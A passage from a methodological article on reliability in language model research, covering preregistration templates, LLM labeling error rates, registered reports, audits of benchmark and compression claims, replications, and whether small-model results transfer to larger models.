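| Llama, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
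| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant effect, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall rate gives the two groups equal weight. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but the 70-billion-parameter model produced false positives as often as the smallest one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

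These are the error rates for an average combination of model and prompt. A researcher who could pick the combination after seeing the results could get false positives far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination gave a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Labeling about 145,000 texts with GPT-4o and its smaller version, using several prompts, cost only roughly $520 in total.

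In the same data, a single combination gives a false positive about 27% of the time, averaged over the seven best models. Preregistering one combination could therefore cut the rate from about 70% to roughly 27%, but not to the 5% that a significance test is supposed to guarantee. The remaining errors come from the labels themselves, so preregistration would not prevent them. Using 100 human labels and no model labels lowered the rate to about 10%, although such a small sample can easily miss real effects.

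The human results come from samples, so they may also be wrong. In 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the estimates from human and model labels did not differ significantly. In many of these cases, the p-value was probably just above 0.05 for one set of labels and just below it for the other. Baumann and colleagues found that their overall error rates changed little when they allowed for this uncertainty.

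### What Vaccaro's template fixes

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the choices that researchers can most easily change after seeing a result.

| Choice | What the researcher records | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version and access date, or the exact file and number of bits for a downloaded model | A provider updates the model under the same name |
| Prompts | Full text, including system messages and worked examples | A small rewording shifts the answers |
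| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings, seeds, length limit and number of retries | One condition gets more room to reason |
| Refusals and malformed outputs | Whether to retry, exclude or score them as a category | Excluding refusals removes the hardest cases |
| LLM judge | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens if it refuses or judges disagree | Another judge prefers the other condition |
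| Exclusions | Rules for removing runs or responses | Outliers disappear only when they hurt |
| Pilot runs | Number of prompts and models tried, and whether their results shaped the hypothesis | The registered prompt is the one that happened to work |

The last row deals with a weakness in ordinary preregistration. A researcher who tries fifteen prompts and registers the best one has followed the rules, but the prompt may have won by luck. Recording the fifteen attempts lets readers take this into account. For the coding study, the entry might be:

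"We tried six prompts on 20 practice problems with the original model and chose the fourth because it produced the fewest unreadable answers. We have not run any prompt on HumanEval."

Researchers testing several models or prompts have to list them all beforehand and report every result. An effect in all three registered models is much stronger evidence than an effect in three models chosen from six. Vaccaro also allows plans that depend on a pilot, if researchers register the rule first. For example, they may register that they will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

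Vaccaro has not tested whether researchers who use the template report fewer false results. If researchers leave pilot runs out of the record, nobody can check what is missing. Even an honestly completed template does not make one configuration representative. Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that when results depend on small changes in design and journals reward novelty, researchers will preregister designs that differ from earlier ones and produce careful studies that contradict each other. Anchoring in language models could easily become such a case. Registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining their results would make this less likely.

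### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose running the deciding test on a model released after registration. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. This also protects against trial runs that the researcher leaves out of the pilot record.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labeled 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before public chatbots, so the share written by AI should be zero. In the second, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. No diet or treatment began between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labeled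 at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

The test covered 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt was neutral, one suggested that polished wording was a sign of AI, and one described the diet treatment as promising. Other configurations changed the sampling settings or put ten items into one request. The protocol would have blocked a configuration that succeeded on one model but failed on the next model released. It would have blocked 17 of 23 successful manipulations in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%).

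These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of diaries would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so about 69% of its "manipulations" would fail on the next try. Thomas and colleagues set this threshold low on purpose, to catch small shifts. By their calculation, a result would need to reach 59% to be significant, and only two of the 184 usable diary results did. Most of the successful manipulations in this task may therefore be noise.

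Their full results allow a better comparison:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which at least one configuration succeeded | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Successful configurations that succeeded again on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Success rate of all configurations on all models | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

The first row shows what a researcher could achieve by trying all 11 configurations on a model and reporting the best one. The second row shows what the researcher could still achieve after committing to a successful configuration and moving to the next model. The drop from 63% or 83% to about 27% is large, and it is a better measure of what the protocol achieves than the share blocked.

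In the diary task, a configuration that had already worked was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model, so the search gave the researcher almost no advantage. In the review task, it was about twice as likely as any other to work. Four of the six manipulations that carried over used requests with ten reviews at once, which led several Google and Anthropic models to label some human reviews as AI-written. Waiting for a new model therefore doesn't remove a bias that many models share.

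The researchers also considered someone who tries to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that has given the most extreme result or succeeded most often. At least 60% of these attempts still failed on the next model. When they looked at one company's models at a time, the protocol blocked at least half of the manipulations, but some of these groups were very small.

To check whether a safeguard could also block real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. An effect found on one model reappeared on the next about as often as it did in a retest of the same model.

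#### The preregistered test

Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, failed on Grok.

The Wilson interval for 6 of 7 is 49% to 97%, so the protocol might block almost every manipulation or only half of them. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the seven results as independent. They all come from the same pair of models, six use the same 100 pairs of diaries, and two use the same prompt with sampling settings that make almost no difference. The result is also weak evidence that the protocol beats chance. On Grok, 17 of all 22 results fell short of the bar, so about five of seven configurations picked at random would have failed.

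GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and was not on its list of earlier models. Including it did not make the protocol look better, because without it the starting point would be GPT 5.3, and all five configurations that had succeeded on GPT 5.3 failed on Grok.

#### When a small project can wait

For a study registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next eligible model would have been 10.3 days and the average 14.5. These figures cover releases from four large companies, excluding models labeled "mini", "lite", "nano" or "small". A project limited to small models, or to one company's models, would need its own rule and might wait much longer.

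Waiting makes sense when the claim is about current models in general or when the model is only a tool for labeling data, provided the project can afford another run. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* puts the cost of repeating a paper's experiments on a new model between nothing and $5,000. For a researcher with a few hundred test items and a finished script, the cost is usually near the bottom of that range.

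A researcher can't use the protocol for a claim about one particular model, such as how compression affects Qwen3-0.6B. It is also a poor fit for projects with deadlines of about a week, and for studies of a model's internal activations if researchers have to rebuild the method for each new design.

Fine-tuning studies have less need to wait for an unreleased model, because the fine-tuned model doesn't exist until the researcher trains it. Registering the plan and the seeds before the first training run gives some of the same protection, though readers still have to trust that no earlier run took place. Researchers who can't wait for a release can instead set aside a second model family or a new set of items for the final test, but readers then have to trust that these weren't tested earlier.

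If the project can wait, other people should be able to tell from the eligibility rule whether a new release qualifies. The rule also needs a time limit:

"We will use the first chat model with 1 to 4 billion parameters that Alibaba, Google or Meta releases for download after today. We will skip it if more than half of its outputs are unreadable. If no model qualifies within 60 days, we will report our pilot results as exploratory."

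### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have longer experience with a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report. A journal reviews the research plan before the researchers collect any data. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

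In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share t of the tested hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is

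power × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

Without selection, the expected share of positive results can't be higher than the studies' statistical power. For that share to reach 96%, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and the studies would need at least 96% power, far above the usual target of 80%. Selection between the experiment and the journal is a much more likely explanation.

The 44% is harder to interpret. With 80% power, the formula gives roughly this rate if about half of the hypotheses are true. But researchers choose whether to submit a registered report. They may use the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as repeats of disputed findings, because the journal will publish a null result, and may save safer predictions for ordinary papers. The 52-point gap therefore combines the effect of the format with any difference in the hypotheses tested. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias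 a plausible factor and do not claim that it explains the whole gap.

Poor quality is a less likely explanation for the null results in registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria, and the registered reports scored much higher for rigor.

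Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of its tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers in the field, found that 8.4% of tests in registered reports were significant (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in other papers (21.5% to 36.4%). If there were no true hypotheses to choose, self-selection can't easily explain this gap. The difference in topics between the two groups didn't explain it either.

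A registered report also brings outside review of the methods and a promise of publication, and the promise alone would lead to more published null results, so these comparisons don't show what a dated file would achieve on its own. For ordinary preregistration, the evidence is weaker and mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) did not find a lower share of positive results in preregistered studies than in similar studies that were not preregistered. It cites two earlier comparisons that did find a lower share, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other, but their preregistered groups also included registered reports.

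Random assignment would remove self-selection, because researchers would no longer choose the format themselves. Nosek (2022) proposed such an experiment in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*. A version for language model research could be much quicker, because teams could finish a registered study in days.

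## How published claims fare in audits and replications

Few language model researchers preregister their work, so others can usually check a claim only after publication. An audit compares many published claims or rankings with the evidence behind them. A replication repeats an experiment, sometimes with better controls.

### State-of-the-art claims

At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of abstracts mention "state-of-the-art". The usual evidence for this claim is the best average score over a set of tasks. In *Position*, cited in the first section, YongKyung Oh tested how much that average leaves out. Oh compared every pair of the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards (the top 14 on two of them), for a total of 1,702 pairs. The leaderboards covered language, speech, vision, video, tabular data and time series.

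In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It stays ahead after the removal of the fifth of the tasks that favor it most.

Oh called a pair of models fragile if the leader failed any of these three tests. Suppose one model beats another by 12 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. Its average is 0.3 points higher, but it fails all three tests, and removing the task it won reverses the order.

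The share of fragile pairs was 52% across all ten leaderboards, ranging from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard. The two leaderboards for large language models were among the more stable, at 39% and 44%, so the paper's "more than half" does not apply to them. But on MMLU the share was highest among the top ten models, where state-of-the-art claims are most common.

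These percentages describe pairs of models on leaderboards, and most of the pairs are comparisons that nobody has published as a claim, such as the third model against the seventeenth. Passing the tests is also weak evidence when there are few tasks. On a speech recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three tests, but only 9% differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired scores.

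Oh found similar failure rates with 7 MMLU subjects as with 57, and concluded that adding tasks does not make rankings less fragile. This is not very surprising, because the three tests measure how evenly a lead is spread over the tasks. Adding tasks would make the measurement of that spread more precise without making the spread more even.

### Claims that a compressed model matches the original

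Developers often release compressed models with claims such as "negligible degradation". Singh audited 17 of these claims from method papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. One was ineligible because its source did not contain the quoted sentence, which left 16.

Singh could not assess five of the 16. Four lacked a necessary number, such as the sample size or the original model's score, and for some the only evidence was a picture of a chart. The fifth used an image-captioning score that is not based on marking items right or wrong.

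For the other 11, Singh checked whether the test had enough items to establish equivalence within 2 points. None of the sources reported how often the two models disagreed, so Singh estimated this from similar comparisons. Ten claims had enough items. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. That requirement assumes a disagreement rate of 13.0%. If the rate were below 11.9%, 1,838 items would have been enough, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate had rates below 11.9%.

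The true number of undersized tests may be higher. Singh's formula contains an error, described in an earlier section, and correcting it raises every required number of items by about 39%. GPTQ would then need about 2,780 items, and some of the other ten could fall short too.

The audit is still good evidence that poor reporting and low power are separate problems. None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none released item-level results for the tasks in its claim. Outside researchers therefore cannot run a paired test on those claims, however many items the developers used.

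Singh also examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models whose item-level results were public. In 71% of them, the test was too small to establish either equivalence within 2 points or a significant difference. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

Claims that one compression method beats another may be even less secure. In a preregistered experiment, Singh compared two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two tests. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model, and Singh drew that sample five times. In five of the eight model-test combinations, which method did better depended on the sample. Averages over the five draws were more stable.

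The audit was preregistered, but its result still depended partly on how Singh read one sentence in the plan about which margin to use. The count of undersized tests went from 1 to 5, then to 4, then back to 1, mostly because Singh changed that reading and later restored it. The figure of 4 was public for ten days. Singh disclosed every change.

### A ban on "to be" and a ban on "very"

A replication can test the explanation of a result as well as the result itself. In an earlier study, Rodney Jehu-Appiah reported that telling language models to write in E-Prime (English without any form of the verb "to be") raised their accuracy by 14.1 points on causal reasoning and 15.5 on ethical dilemmas. The proposed explanation was that a model that cannot write "the cause is X" has to spell out how the cause works. But the study compared E-Prime only with ordinary prompts, so perhaps any extra instruction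 would have helped.

An active control, which resembles the treatment in every way except the supposed active ingredient, can separate these explanations. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) added a ban on 20 filler words, such as "very", "just" and "basically". This ban still requires the model to monitor its wording, but it removes no words needed for logic. If removing "to be" is what improves reasoning, the filler ban should do almost nothing. Jehu-Appiah recorded that prediction before scoring any answers.

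The experiment used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and 130 questions from seven kinds of reasoning task. Each model was to answer every question four times under each of five conditions, for a total of 15,600 trials (130 × 4 × 6 × 5).

| Extra instruction | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | |
| Avoid "to be" | 86.7% | +3.7 points |
| Check assumptions, alternatives and logic | 87.2% | +4.2 |
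| Avoid "to have" | 88.0% | +5.0 |
| Avoid 20 filler words | 89.0% | +6.0 |

Since the trivial ban helped more than the ban on "to be", the gain from E-Prime is no evidence for the proposed mechanism. Removing the verb could still have a small benefit that the effort of avoiding such a common word cancels out. A second piece of evidence for the mechanism also did not replicate. The earlier study had found a strong negative correlation (−0.75) between models in how E-Prime affected each task, but the correlations averaged 0.005 across the 15 pairs of models in the new study.

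The data have some flaws, but these don't seem to change the result. Jehu-Appiah dropped unreadable answers instead of marking them wrong, which removed 5% to 8% of answers in each condition. Only the E-Prime condition let models retry after breaking the ban, and the main analysis left out the 1,231 retried answers, nearly half of that condition. With them included, E-Prime scores about 86.3%, which is still the smallest gain. Many answers are also missing from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that gained most from the filler ban. Without that model, and counting only answers that obeyed the bans, the gain is 5.7 points with the filler ban and 4.1 with E-Prime.

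The replication then overclaims in favor of a new explanation, that any constraint helps by pushing a model away from fluent but shallow phrasing. Jehu-Appiah acknowledges forming this explanation after seeing the results. But the paper also states that the four instructions rank in "perfect inverse order" of how deeply they affect the language of reasoning, although the middle two are reversed by its own ranking. It says that all six models did better under constraints, but its results show GPT-4o-mini doing worse under all three word bans. A direct test of the new explanation would require predictions made before another run.

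### How many parameters GPT-5.5 has

OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate it from what the models know. A model cannot work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small college opened, so it has to store the fact in its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, tested 89 models of known size, and fitted a line:

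A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where A is the average score and N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving for N turns a score into a size. With this slope, one extra point of score (0.01) raises the estimated size by 17%, and five points more than double it. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread widely on Twitter.

The researchers Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code, found two main faults, and published their findings on the forum LessWrong as *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*.

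The first problem was in the scoring. A wrong answer cost one point and a refusal cost nothing, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a level. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with this floor and −0.39 without it, while those with over 500 billion averaged 0.57 and 0.51. Removing the floor makes the line relating score to model size much steeper, so GPT-5.5's lead over the largest open models implies a smaller difference in size.

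The second fault was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. These included a quarter of the questions about individual researchers, because other researchers had the same names. Another question was which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson.

| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
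|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |
| Re-analysis without the floor or the 131 questions | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li's revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The floor affected the estimates far more than the ambiguous questions did. Li replied under the post that removing the floor alone moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion. Other reasonable settings gave values from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper has no penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer affects the estimates. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

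The re-analysis does not show that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, and Benjamin and Lawrence warn against reading it that way. A commenter objected that the corrected scoring fits the models of known size less well, with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.815 instead of 0.917. The code did contradict the paper, but that doesn't make the unfloored score the better measure. A score that fits better is not necessarily the better measure either. Benjamin and Lawrence tried a smaller penalty that fitted better than Li's, with an R² of 0.925, but gave estimates they considered too low. The three intervals in the table overlap between 3.2 and 8.3 trillion parameters.

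Other findings in Li's paper still held after the re-analysis. Accuracy on obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer open models are no more accurate on these facts than older ones of the same size. The re-analysis took each person 8 to 10 hours with AI coding tools and was possible because Li had released the code and data.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many groups reported that reinforcement learning had improved the mathematical reasoning of small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested several of these models, all with the same software and settings.

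Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each, which changed only the sampling of answers, not the training. A common test, AIME'24, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, because with 30 independently sampled answers the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Either way, a single run is weak evidence of a gain of a few points, and they recommend averaging at least ten. Moving one model between five computer clusters also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

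The gains reported for several 1.5-billion-parameter models fell within the spread of repeated runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model they started from, so a single run could not have established them. This is weaker evidence that the gains are zero, because averaging many runs can reveal a gain smaller than that spread. Reinforcement learning helped models without earlier reasoning training, such as Qwen2.5-Math, more, but they often scored below the developer's own instruction-tuned versions. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, carried over better to new tests.

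#### Starting scores that were too low

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the official figures for the same Qwen models. The forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, adds that in several cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured original. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced similar gains without training. Ameya Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, so the two works are not fully independent.

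*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of such a gain comes from parsing alone. Training on mathematics teaches a model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. Before this training, a Qwen model answered a multiple-choice science question with "The correct answer is B". After it, the model put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a parser that looks only for boxes marks the first answer wrong.

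Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with parsers from public code and once with a parser that also accepts an answer stated in the text. The results pooled four pairs of original and trained 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain from training fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the second parser, so 82% of it was a change in format. A second estimate of that share, from language models that read a sample of the responses without being told which model wrote them, was 77%.

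These figures come from outputs that Lyu generated, not from the developers' published results, and Lyu also chose which parsers to apply to which tests. The 82% covers only comparisons with a clear gain, and including all the others with any reported change lowers it to 75%. For a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, almost none of the gain came from format. Anyone who has stored the outputs can run this check without new training or a graphics card. Parsing can matter as much in other settings. In a small test on one unmodified model, Singh raised its score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only how the software picked out the answer.

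#### Random rewards and model families

"Spurious Rewards", the random-reward study described in the first section, was one of the seven papers in the essay. A low starting score could explain part of the gain it reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but researchers still disagree about what explains the rest.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model toward recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as an explanation because its own training data do not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems already. *Checking the Checkers* reports that another study found stable gains on a clean test only with correct rewards, which supports the contamination explanation. It also reports that a third study found gains from random rewards in models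 outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen cannot explain.

Later work suggests that such results depend on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of the first stage of training and the other shortly afterward, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more on average, and its results varied more. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from the starting model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, similarly argue that surprising results of this kind depend on how well the model already suits the task. A small project may therefore get different results even from two versions of the same model.

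Variation between training runs can be small. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on coding problems with three seeds for each of three settings. The standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models. Results varied far more between seeds in the Greek reasoning study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, but the two studies differ in training method, model and test, so neither reliably indicates how much variation to expect in another project.

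### What audits cannot show

None of these studies shows what share of published claims are wrong, because none used a random sample of papers. Chandak and colleagues picked seven papers that had been popular on social media, where surprising results spread most easily. Benjamin and Lawrence chose Li's paper because its numbers looked suspicious. The researchers who re-examined the RLHF study had wanted to build on it, and Jehu-Appiah retested his or her own claim.

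Singh included every eligible claim from three defined groups of sources but warns against treating the results as rates for the field. Claims had to appear in prose or a table caption, which excluded developers who put two scores side by side and let readers draw the conclusion. None of the 16 claims stated a margin, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 17% of all such claims stating one.

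Auditors are more likely to find errors in papers that release their code and models. Benjamin and Lawrence could find the hidden floor because Li had published the code, and Lyu could compare parsers because the developers had released both the original and the trained models. A paper that releases nothing may contain the same faults, but auditors can only report that they could not check it. Counting confirmed errors would therefore make open researchers look worse than those who release nothing.

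A claim can fail an audit and still be true. Singh calls none of the 16 claims false. A compressed model may well match its original even if the developer never showed that it does, and testing such a claim usually takes new data.

A random sample of about 100 papers would be enough to estimate the share of overstated claims to within 10 percentage points. The auditors would have to define "overstated" before reading the papers and count any they could not check separately.

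## Experiments on whether small-model results hold for larger models

A result can pass every check described so far and still hold only for small models. Researchers on modest budgets often study only small models, then state their conclusions as if they also applied to large ones.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, spell out what that step assumes. They define a training recipe ψ as everything the researcher controls in training a model, including its size, data and settings. The effect of a change a on an outcome y is

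τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(no change) | ψ]

or the average outcome with the change minus the average without it. Applying a result from a small recipe ψ′ to a large one assumes that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). Small runs alone can't test this equation, because one side of it is about large models. More seeds and more test items only make the other side more precise.

Small-model results sometimes hold for larger models well enough to be useful. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But most such successes are in predicting validation loss, and an ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models.

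Another shortcut is to use fine-tuning in place of pretraining, a model's initial training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, which makes a model memorize more. According to König and colleagues, experiments that make this substitution therefore tend to overestimate how much private text a model will leak.

### Choosing training data with small models

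AI companies often train small models on several datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that worked best. They usually give every small model the same hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this makes the comparison unfair, because each dataset has its own best settings. The team that trains the large model will tune the hyperparameters for the chosen dataset, so it is more useful to compare datasets at their best settings.

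Researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text, and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text. At one common learning rate, DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Each comparison used three seeds, but testing only one learning rate would have missed the reversal.

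A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by about

−ηa + η²b/2

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves back up along the way. Here are two invented datasets:

| Learning rate | Dataset A (a = 1.0, b = 10) | Dataset B (a = 0.9, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0088 |
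| 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.070 |
| Best rate for each dataset | −0.050 | −0.101 |

Dataset A reduces the loss more at the low rate, and dataset B does so at the high one.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the b term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, with small models of 70 to 125 million parameters and large ones of 774 million and one billion. They tuned the large models separately for each dataset and ran more than 20,000 training runs in total. At the usual learning rates, the small models' rankings of the datasets had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the 774-million-parameter model's ranking, where 1 means identical rankings. At the lower rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three small models.

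The one-step calculation explains the reversals better than it explains the remedy. In the table, a low learning rate favors dataset A, although dataset B is better when each is trained at its own best rate. The support for the remedy therefore comes from the measured correlations and a proof for a much simpler kind of model. The experiments also stop at one billion parameters and cover only pretraining in which the model sees each text once, so a project that fine-tunes for several passes would have to test the remedy before relying on it.

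### Gains that come from unequal tuning

The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Many published variants reportedly beat it. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 had used a single fixed learning rate.

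Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, trying learning rates across a thousandfold range. With each method at its best rate, the average accuracies of all ten on mathematics problems were within 0.84 points of each other. The best rates for plain LoRA and one variant differed by a factor of ten, so a single shared rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. They also found similar peak scores in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so this small-model result has direct evidence at larger sizes.

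*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how large a false gain can be. At a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. Plain LoRA starts with much smaller updates, so it learns little at that rate. The study reports that such gains often disappear after a full hyperparameter search.

A gain that survives careful tuning in a small model may shrink in a larger one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied setup made it up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best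 new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A project that tested only the smaller size would have measured a real gain but probably overstated it for larger models. The result at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain because the researchers predicted the best settings from smaller models instead of searching for them.

Other conditions affect the ranking of optimizers even after careful tuning. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked some optimizers differently than Wen, Hall and colleagues did. They think this is largely because its most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, meaning less text per update.

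### Scaling laws from very small models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The most common form is

L = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the researcher estimates the other values from completed runs. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

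Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute to poor tuning the fact that scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters had seemed unreliable in earlier work. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen sets of hyperparameters per size, they could see no law. With 16 they could not estimate the law reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters, a point of dispute in earlier studies, made little difference.

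Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that at least one comes that close is 28% for the smaller model (1 − 0.921⁴) and 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

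If the training data grow in proportion to the model, the compute for a run rises with the square of model size. Trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest model sizes therefore takes only about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

#### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to a question with a known answer, which was whether normalization layers should go before or after each main step in a model. These layers keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, placed them after each step (post-norm). Most later models place them before it (pre-norm), but researchers took nearly three years to settle on this.

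The experiment compared pre-norm and post-norm models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune, and its loss fell faster as compute increased over the tested range. At the two smaller sizes, post-norm had about four times as many tuning trials as pre-norm, so too little tuning doesn't explain its worse results there. At 134 million parameters, both had 128 trials, and the researchers say post-norm could have used more.

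For much larger models, the fitted curves predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error, but that post-norm would eventually do better if each had its own. The researchers chose pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data. That is a reasonable judgment, but they already knew the accepted answer, which would not be possible for someone studying an open question.

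#### Why long extrapolations fail

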